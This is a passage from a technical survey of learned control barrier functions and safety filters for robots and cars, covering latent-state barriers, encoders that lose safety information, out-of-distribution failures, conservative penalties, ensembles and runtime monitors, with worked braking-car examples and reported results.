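Castañeda and colleagues compared the barrier with two simpler filters, each of which samples 200 controls and picks the acceptable one closest to the nominal command. The density filter accepts controls to which a behavior-cloning model assigns high likelihood. The ensemble filter accepts controls for which several dynamics models make similar predictions. Each table cell gives the percentage of time spent in collision (or outside the room), followed by the total squared change to the nominal commands. Results for the two simpler filters are at the threshold with the fewest collisions.

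| Filter | Room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 / 0 | 81.0 / 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3 / 109 | 1.6 / 278 |
| Density filter | 2.5 / 189 | 8.8 / 751 |
| Ensemble filter | 42.9 / 53 | 78.6 / 43 |

The barrier led to fewer collisions than the density filter with much less intervention, even though the density filter's model used the true state. This is probably because the density filter checks only whether a control is familiar now, while the derivative condition also limits how quickly the machine can approach the edge of the familiar region. Part of the gap may arise because both simpler filters apply the nominal command unchanged when none of the 200 controls is acceptable.

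The remaining collisions are still significant. In a 50-second drive, 1.6% is about 0.8 seconds of contact with a wall.

### Smoother barriers from safe and failed images

For some tasks, people can recognize a failure in an image but can't write a formula for it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of candies without spilling them. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to tell the corresponding latent states apart. Its output replaces the safety measurement ℓ in the discounted recursion that *V-OCBF* also uses. Reinforcement learning inside the latent dynamics model then produces Q(z, u), the safety value of control u in latent state z.

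This works for a filter that switches to a safe policy in an emergency, but less well for one that makes small corrections. A classifier's output is nearly constant apart from a jump where failures begin. The learned values have the same shape, so almost every control appears equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of the value function is at most a fixed multiple of the classifier's, provided that γL_f < 1, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics over one step. This shows that a smooth classifier is sufficient for smooth values, but not that it is necessary. The problem does occur in their example of a simulated car.

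They address this with a penalty that pushes the classifier's slope toward a chosen constant on straight lines between safe and failed latent states, which requires no extra labels. They also take half of the data used to learn Q from a task-directed policy. Normally these data come from the safe policy, which may never try to grasp the bag, so the learned values are unreliable for the commands that the filter has to evaluate.

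At run time, the filter samples thousands of controls and picks the one closest to the nominal command among those that keep a fixed share of the best available safety value. On the real arm, each filter had 60 trials:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to a safe policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Latent barrier, no slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
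| Latent barrier with slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The slope penalty made the filter more useful, but the trials can't show whether it improved safety, because no filter allowed a spill. Sixty trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. The data from the task-directed policy did affect safety. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, the filter trained without that data allowed spills in 20% of trials.

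### New obstacles and new robots

Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, use a latent state to plan arm motions. Their encoder represents the joint angles and hand position of a seven-joint arm as seven numbers, which a planner adjusts step by step until the decoded hand position reaches the target. When a step would lower the barrier function h too much, a correction moves the step back along the gradient of h. An exact geometric simulator then checks the decoded path for collisions.

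With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans made with the barrier succeeded, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 settings of a planner that used a collision classifier instead. When the obstacle could be in one of four positions and the barrier also received that position, 83.8% succeeded. In the most general test, with fully random obstacles, success fell to 33.0%, far below the original classifier-based planner's 70.5% in comparable random scenarios.

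Ravula and Ramesh attribute this partly to their training steps, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles. The corrected planner visits other states, where h is often already negative. The condition then requires only a small increase in h. For example, if the allowed decrease is 5% per step, h must rise from −1 to at least −0.95 in the next step.

Even with one fixed obstacle, 11.8% of the decoded paths still collided when Ravula and Ramesh set the barrier condition to allow no decrease in h. Errors in h and in the approximate correction may explain some of these collisions. Ravula and Ramesh also point out that a step can satisfy the latent barrier condition and still decode into an unsafe motion.

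*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) shares one latent filter among different robots. The filter uses a reachability value and a safe policy instead of a derivative condition. Its latent state has a separate part for each link of the robot's arms, containing the link's position and velocity and information about nearby objects. The filter can therefore run on arms with different numbers of joints.

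They trained it on four two-armed robots at a time and tested it on all five, in five simulated tasks with an added obstacle. Without a filter, 64.1% of runs had a collision. The filter reduced this to 39.8% on the training robots and 49.8% on the robot left out. After training only on arms with six joints, the filter reduced collisions on a robot with seven joints per arm from 66.0% to 60.4%. On another left-out robot, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. Training on four robots instead of one lowered the average collision rate on unfamiliar robots from 54.4% to 49.8%. These rates are far too high for a safety system, but they suggest that some knowledge about avoiding obstacles transfers between robots when the latent state also describes the robot's body.

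### When the encoder loses the danger

No latent barrier h(z) can distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one if both have the same latent state z, however well h is trained. It either certifies the unsafe state, if h(z) is non-negative, or excludes the safe one, if h(z) is negative.

For the braking car, a single photograph of the wall shows the distance but not the speed. If speeds up to 20 m/s are possible, a safety certificate based on that image alone must exclude distances under 40 meters. An encoder that also uses earlier images, like that of Castañeda and colleagues, can avoid this problem. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists three causes of such ambiguity: the sensors don't record the relevant difference, the encoder discards it, or the model doesn't combine past observations correctly.

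In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a simulated robot has to leave a hot surface before it overheats, but ordinary color images don't show its temperature. A filter trained on these images failed to act in time, while one that also had infrared images accelerated the robot out of the hot region.

A latent state can also omit a danger that is visible in the camera images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, had a planner push a ball through a maze with a movable block that was clearly visible in the images. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. They compared safety filters based on three latent states: the planner's own, one whose encoder learned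 to predict both motion and safety labels, and one from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

| Latent state | Pairs the filter judged correctly | Unsafe pushes allowed because of the block | Safe pushes refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Trained on motion and safety | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

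The planner's latent state had 192 dimensions and the separate encoder's had only 20, so a lack of dimensions wasn't the cause. An encoder trained to predict its own next latent state can do so accurately while ignoring a block that never moves. Adding safety labels to its training helped surprisingly little, although this is one result from one environment.

Mootz and colleagues used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that it would allow about 2% of all unsafe pushes. All three filters met this target, but the one that used the planner's latent state allowed 15.3% of the pushes that were unsafe because of the block. Most dangers in the data came from the walls, so the filter could miss this many block-related dangers and still meet the overall target.

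A filter that uses a latent state can perform nearly as well as one that uses the true state if the latent state retains the information needed for safety. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), an image-based safe policy avoided failure from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a policy that used the true state.

### Transferring a guarantee to the physical system

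A verifier may prove that h satisfies the derivative condition for the latent dynamics model, but the physical machine is safe only if further conditions hold. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out these conditions in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*.

One requirement is a bound on the model's error. Let e be the largest difference between the model's prediction and the actual motion of the latent state, over all physical states in the region. If h has Lipschitz constant L and α(h) = γh, the true rate of change satisfies

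ḣ ≥ −γh − Le.

The machine may then leave the set where h ≥ 0, but it stays where h ≥ −Le/γ. The bound has to hold at every state, so a small average prediction error on logged images isn't enough.

The other requirement is that no unsafe physical state may map to a latent state in the certified set. An accurate latent model doesn't guarantee this, as *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves with a two-variable system whose encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂. For example, let ẋ₁ = u and ẋ₂ = x₂, and call a state safe if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The latent model ż = u is exact, so e = 0, and h(z) = 1 − z is a valid barrier for it. If x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ starts at 0.01, x₂ grows exponentially and the system becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds, while h stays at 1. No monitor that uses only the latent state and the controls can detect the failure, because both are identical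 in a run where x₂ starts at 0 and stays there.

The outcome is better if the discarded variable dies out or stays within limits. Let s(x) be a function that is non-negative exactly at the safe physical states, and let D be the most that s can fall below its value at a chosen reference state among states with the same latent state. If h never exceeds s at the reference states, then a machine that starts where h ≥ 0 satisfies

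s(x) ≥ −(Le/γ + D)

at all later times. For example, suppose an encoder can't distinguish speeds between 8 and 10 m/s. If s = d − v²/10 and the reference speed is 8 m/s, then D is 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 meters. A designer has to build both margins into h and then check the derivative condition again at the new boundary, where it may fail, as it did for the car with an inaccurate distance sensor.

In tests with learned encoders for a pole balanced on a moving cart, D indicated which encoders would give a useful bound, but e did not. But measuring D requires the true physical states, which a log of images and controls doesn't contain.

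## How learned barriers fail on states the data does not cover

Training constrains a barrier at the samples and, if the barrier is smooth, a short distance around them. Farther away, its value depends on how the network or polynomial extrapolates. The barrier may certify as safe states from which failure is unavoidable. It may also have the right value but the wrong slope, or require more than the machine's controls can deliver. The safety filter makes these errors more likely because its corrections take the machine to states not in the log.

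### The braking car above 10 m/s

Suppose that no car in the log ever drives faster than 10 m/s, and that training returns the barrier

h = d − 2v.

Under full braking, h changes at a rate of 10 − v. This rate is nonnegative up to 10 m/s, so the barrier is valid at every speed in the log. It is also cautious, requiring 20 meters at 10 m/s when the car needs only 10 to stop. A network can easily extend this linear rule to higher speeds, but the true stopping distance, v²/10, grows with the square of the speed.

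| Speed | Distance at which h = 0 | Stopping distance | Rate of change of h under full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 2.5 m | +5 |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 22.5 m | −5 |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 40 m | −10 |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 90 m | −20 |

Between 10 and 20 m/s, the certified set is no longer control-invariant, but the car can still stop before the wall from every certified state in this range. At 15 m/s and 30 meters, for example, the car leaves the set even under full braking, yet it stops 7.5 meters short of the wall. Above 20 m/s, the barrier certifies states from which the car can't stop in time. At 30 m/s, it certifies a distance of 60 meters, but a car braking fully from there still hits the wall at 17 m/s.

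With α(h) = h, the safety filter requires u ≤ (d − 3v)/2. A car coasting at 30 m/s can therefore keep coasting until it is 90 meters from the wall, where full braking must begin for the car to stop in time. The filter instead brakes gently at first and takes about half a second to reach full braking, so the car hits the wall at about 8 m/s. The quadratic program has a solution throughout that half second, so an engineer who watches only for infeasible steps gets no warning until it is too late to avoid the crash.

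The barrier also doesn't keep the car at speeds the data covers. At 10 m/s and 200 meters from the wall, the filter allows any acceleration the engine can produce. One remedy is to certify only states where both d − 2v and 10 − v are non-negative. Full braking keeps the car in this smaller set, whatever the network predicts at higher speeds, but the car can then never go faster than 10 m/s, even on an empty road.

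### A correct value with the wrong slope

A filter that solves a quadratic program uses the gradient of h as well as its value. At a speed of 10 m/s and a distance of 18 meters, the best barrier, d − v²/10, equals 8 and falls at a rate of 2 per additional m/s. The filter requires −10 − 2u ≥ −8, so the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more.

Suppose a network has the correct value of h and the correct slope in d at this state, but its slope in v is +0.5 instead of −2. The constraint becomes −10 + 0.5u ≥ −8, which requires an acceleration of at least 4 m/s² toward the wall. An engineer who compared only the values of h with its true values would find no error at this state.

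Ravula and Ramesh's arm planner did better with several obstacle positions than with one. They suspect that interpolating between positions forced the network to learn a smoother function with more informative gradients.

The wrong slope is even more harmful when no allowed control meets the constraint, because the software still has to send a command. In their two robot locomotion tasks, Tabbara and Sibai choose the allowed control closest to meeting the constraint. For the car with h = d − 2v at 15 m/s and 30 meters, the constraint requires braking at 7.5 m/s², so this rule correctly selects full braking. But with the wrong slope at 10 m/s and 12 meters, the constraint requires an acceleration of 16 m/s², so the same rule selects full acceleration.

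A filter that switches to a separate safe policy when h gets too low doesn't need the gradient of h, but the safe policy must work in the states where it takes over.

### How the filter creates unfamiliar states

Every correction moves the machine away from the path the nominal controller would have taken. If that controller learned from demonstrations, its next command may be poor because the state is less familiar, which leads to more corrections and even less familiar states. This can happen even with a perfect barrier.

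Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured the effect on diffusion policies, which generate robot motions by gradually refining random noise. They trained one policy for each of three simulated arm tasks, using 200 human demonstrations per task, and then added a ball that moves across the table. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which the arm completed its task:

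| Filter | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| Control barrier function | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Braking along the planned path, no contact allowed | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| Braking along the planned path, gentle contact allowed | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

The barrier filter kept the arm safe but made it nearly useless, because it pushed the arm off the paths the policy was trained on. Römer and colleagues' alternative changes only how fast the arm moves along its path. They also leave speed out of the policy's inputs, so that slowing or stopping the arm doesn't produce inputs unlike the training data. With its safety checks switched off, their controller averaged 70% success. Most of the drop from 91% therefore seems to come from how the controller converts the policy's commands into smooth trajectories, and very little from the braking.

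*PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the same idea to cars. Its barrier filter keeps the planned steering and corrects only the acceleration, because changing the steering could make the car drift toward the next lane. Neither method can help if an obstacle stays on the planned path, because the machine will wait in front of it.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) varies the demonstrations used to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Demonstrators complete the task along curved, left-shifted and right-shifted paths, with no obstacles present, rather than repeating one path. If the hazards are known in advance, they can also show several ways around an obstacle. In tests on a real arm whose usual path was blocked, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 0% for the nominal policies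 to as much as 90%. The varied demonstrations consistently worked better than the same number of ordinary ones.

Huang and colleagues also give a formal argument. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in varied ones, and p_S the distribution that the robot visits under the filter. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two distributions differ. If a share β of the demonstrations is varied, then

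TV((1 − β)p₀ + βp_ν, p_S) ≤ (1 − β)·TV(p₀, p_S) + β·TV(p_ν, p_S).

If the varied demonstrations are closer to p_S than the ordinary ones, mixing them in brings the training data closer too. The inequality is correct, but the conclusion depends mainly on that assumption, which nobody can check before running the robot. The argument also treats p_S as fixed, although a policy trained on new data will visit different states.

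*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds how much reward a filter can cost. Suppose the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered and the nominal policy, a measure of how much their choices differ, is at most δ in every state. The loss in expected total reward is then at most

√2·γε√δ/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest difference that one action can make to the expected total. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this equals about 14,000·√δ. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the total can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for δ below about 0.00005. For a deterministic nominal controller, any correction at all makes the divergence infinite. The theorem therefore applies only to filters that hardly ever intervene.

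The shift can also affect the safe policy that takes over in an emergency. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* tests five learned filters on a simulated car overtaking on a highway with oncoming traffic. Each filter switches to its own safe policy when the predicted safety value, minus a correction for past overestimates, falls to zero. Without a filter, 46% of 50 runs ended in a violation. The best filter reduced this to 2%, but the filter with the largest correction, which switched earliest, still had violations in 22% of runs.

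According to the paper, the safe policies had been trained on trajectories where they took over only at the last moment, so a more cautious threshold gives them control far from any danger, in states they have rarely seen. This is plausible, and it would mean that extra caution can cause crashes. But a large correction also indicates that the value function often overestimated safety, so this filter may simply have been the worst of the five.

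### Conservative barriers

Tabbara and Sibai try to keep the machine near its data by making h lower at unfamiliar states than at familiar ones. At each safe state x in the log, they draw controls v at random and use the learned dynamics to predict the next state x̂_v for each. They then add to the hinge loss the average, over all safe states x, of

w·τ ln Σ exp(h(x̂_v)/τ), summing over the sampled controls v.

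This is a soft maximum, so reducing it pushes every h(x̂_v) down, but mostly the highest ones. For example, if h is 1 at one predicted state and 0 at another, the first receives 81% of the push when τ = 0.7, the value used in the navigation tasks. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty.

The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps a policy from choosing actions merely because their values are overestimated. It lowers the values of sampled actions and raises the value of the logged action. Here, the term corresponding to the logged action would be −h(x′), where x′ is the next state in the log.

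Tabbara and Sibai detach this term from the gradient, so training treats it as a constant. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by raising h at logged states, even where the other loss terms would lower it. With the term detached, the penalty only pushes h down at the sampled states. In their image-based navigation task, 46.7% of runs had collisions without detachment, compared with 1.3% with it.

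The penalty lowers h without requiring it to fall below zero, as a negative label would. At a state that is also in the safe data, the hinge term counteracts the penalty as soon as h drops below the hinge's margin. In the two-dimensional navigation task, the hinge term has twice the weight of the penalty, so h should usually stay positive at such states. At an unfamiliar state, no such term counteracts the penalty.

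Tabbara and Sibai tested labeling every sampled next state unsafe. The violation cost of a simulated swimming robot, averaged over five nominal controllers, was 1.49 without a filter and more than 6 with the resulting filter.

### Results in navigation and locomotion

In the image-based task, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding a round obstacle, and the filter sees only a picture from above. Averaged over the nominal controllers, the conservative barrier reduced collisions from 29% to 1.3%, while the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 95% to 79%. These averages are not quite comparable, because the unfiltered ones cover two controllers and the filtered ones cover three. The additional controller heads for the goal without having learned from the log. The last two columns of the table include only the two controllers that ran both with and without filters, with 50 runs each:

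| Filter | Collisions, all controllers | Success, all controllers | Collisions, same two | Success, same two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29% | 95% |
| Ordinary neural barrier | 14% | 60% | 11% | 73% |
| In-distribution barrier | 34.7% | 96% | 12% | 97% |
| Conservative barrier | 1.3% | 79.3% | 0% | 90% |

In a like-for-like comparison, the conservative barrier eliminated collisions and lowered the success rate by only five percentage points. With the goal-seeking controller, the success rate was only 58% and the collision rate was 4%. Tabbara and Sibai explain that an unverified barrier often violates the derivative condition for some states and controls, and that the nominal controller determines which of those states and controls the filter encounters. Test results with one controller may therefore be weak evidence of how the filter will perform with another.

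The benefit is clearest for the swimming robot. Its average cost was 1.49 without a filter, 2.34 with an ordinary neural barrier, and 0.59 with the conservative barrier, which reduced the average reward only from 0.32 to 0.30. A cost of 1 corresponds to 20 time steps above the speed limit, so 0.59 still means about 12 violations per run. A controller that imitated only the safe runs had a cost of 0.12 without any filter and 0.03 with the conservative barrier. Training the nominal controller on safe runs therefore helped more here than any filter did, though this option requires that the designer can choose the controller.

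Tabbara and Sibai also chose the best values of w and τ separately for each of the three barriers they trained per robot. The ordinary barrier has no such settings, so part of the difference may come from this tuning.

The paper states that the method does not formally guarantee safety or that the system will avoid out-of-distribution states. The penalty applies only to states that the learned model predicts one step from the logged data. If the car's highest logged speed is 10 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² for one 0.1-second step brings it to 10.2 m/s. The penalty lowers h there but may leave it positive, and it never acts directly on h at 30 m/s.

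### Does the penalty shrink the safe set?

Tayal and colleagues object that conservative barriers substantially underestimate the true safe region. They are right in principle, because the penalty also lowers h at unvisited states that are harmless. A barrier trained without any penalty may also be correct in an unfamiliar setting. For example, the one in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* classified a new wall as unsafe.

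Their own measurements give the objection little support, however. On the simulated ground vehicle, they report these safe-set volumes:

| Method | Safe-set volume |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural barrier | 81.9% |
| In-distribution barrier | 83.3% |
| Conservative barrier | 90.9% |
| *V-OCBF* | 92.6% |

The conservative barrier is 1.7 percentage points behind *V-OCBF* and well ahead of the ordinary barrier. Tayal and colleagues also report a volume for methods that have no barrier, so that volume probably depends on which starting states a controller can keep safe, not just on the size of the certified set.

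The test is also an easy one for the penalty, because the vehicle was steered randomly and its log covers most states near its path. If the log came from cautious experts, the penalty would probably exclude many more states.

### Ensembles

Combining several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights may partly cancel their errors. *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2024) tests this on simulated traffic accidents recorded by six cameras on a car. The best ensemble takes a majority vote among 30 filters, which combine three training methods with two pretrained image networks. It correctly classified 77% of safe controls and 81% of unsafe ones. Single networks with about eight times as many parameters as one member correctly classified 51% to 57% of the unsafe controls.

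These are classification results on recorded data, so they don't show whether a car using the ensemble would crash less. The ensemble's advantage was also smaller in towns excluded from training, even though their accident patterns were similar. In one comparison, voting misclassified states 19% less often than the average member did in familiar towns and 10% less often in new ones.

Voting also complicates the safety filter. Averaging several linear constraints gives another linear constraint, but a majority rule is not linear, and finding the control closest to the nominal command that a majority accepts is too slow for real-time use. As a shortcut, Tabbara and Sibai suggest imposing only the constraints of the filters that rejected the nominal command, if those filters form a majority.

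The highway ensemble combines its five filters more permissively. It keeps the nominal command if at least one filter predicts safety after its correction, and otherwise follows the safe policy of the filter with the highest corrected value. The ensemble had violations in 4% of runs, close to the 2% of its best filter, even though another of its filters had violations in 22%. But in an unfamiliar state, this rule may choose the filter with the largest error, since that filter may have the highest value.

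No way of combining an ensemble's outputs helps if all its members make the same mistake. Five networks trained on the car's log could all extrapolate the straight line d − 2v, agree closely at 30 m/s, and certify as safe the same states from which the car cannot avoid a crash.

### Treating disagreement as a failure

Disagreement between networks can reveal some unfamiliar states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this disagreement to correct a particular error of learned dynamics models. In one example, a model was trained on images of a simulated car, none of which showed the car entering a certain forbidden region. When asked to predict what happens there, the model predicted that the car would jump out of the region to a safe place. A safety value computed from such predictions indicates that driving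 into the region is harmless.

To catch this error, Seo and colleagues check the transition, meaning the current latent state together with the control. Checking only the predicted state would miss the error, because the wrongly predicted safe state resembles the training data. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. To measure how much the predictions differ, they subtract the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions from the uncertainty of all predictions combined. The result, u, measures uncertainty due to missing knowledge, with ordinary randomness largely removed.

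They then add every transition with u above a threshold to the failure set. If ℓ is the learned safety measurement, the new one is

min{ℓ, κ(threshold − u)},

with a positive constant κ. Training computes the safety value from this combined measurement, so the filter learns to avoid states from which the machine can no longer return to familiar ones. A simple anomaly detector, as Seo and colleagues point out, can only report that a state is unusual, and the robot still doesn't know what to do.

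In the main simulation, an arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. Each filter ran from 1,000 random starting conditions. Runs that neither succeeded nor failed timed out.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63% | 33% | 4% |
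| Known failures and missing knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Including epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, in the failure set prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary latent filter. Using total uncertainty instead prevented slightly more, but the arm then often failed to finish its task because the filter also avoided outcomes that are random however much data the model has. A failure rate of 20% is still far too high for a safety system.

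Conservative Q-learning did slightly worse than the ordinary latent filter, and Seo and colleagues conclude that conservatism can't replace identifying the failure set. This seems to conflict with Tabbara and Sibai's results, but the two tests differ in task, filter type and how the penalty enters training. Tabbara and Sibai also had safety labels for the logged states, so their penalty supplemented a known unsafe set.

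The threshold for u strongly affects how many unsafe states the filter detects. In a test where the car's data contained no failures, the calibrated threshold produced a filter that detected 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on held-out runs, which limits how often the filter wrongly flags familiar transitions. This does not bound how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none. Huriot and colleagues, who adjust their threshold during operation, write that avoiding all unseen regions can be overly conservative.

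A prediction can also be wrong when the separate prediction networks largely agree. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their model can be wrong even on familiar transitions, and that disagreement between the networks may not reflect the model's true uncertainty. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance pushes it out of such states. They recommend an additional monitor for when these assumptions fail.

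*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) develops a monitor for learned barriers that may not be valid certificates. It tracks how the barrier's value changes from step to step and raises an alarm if the changes look suspicious. For the car with h = d − 2v, such a monitor could react too late. If the car coasts at 30 m/s for one second, d falls from 120 to 90 meters and h falls from 60 to 30. h never falls faster than the derivative condition allows, but by the end of that second only immediate full braking can prevent a crash.
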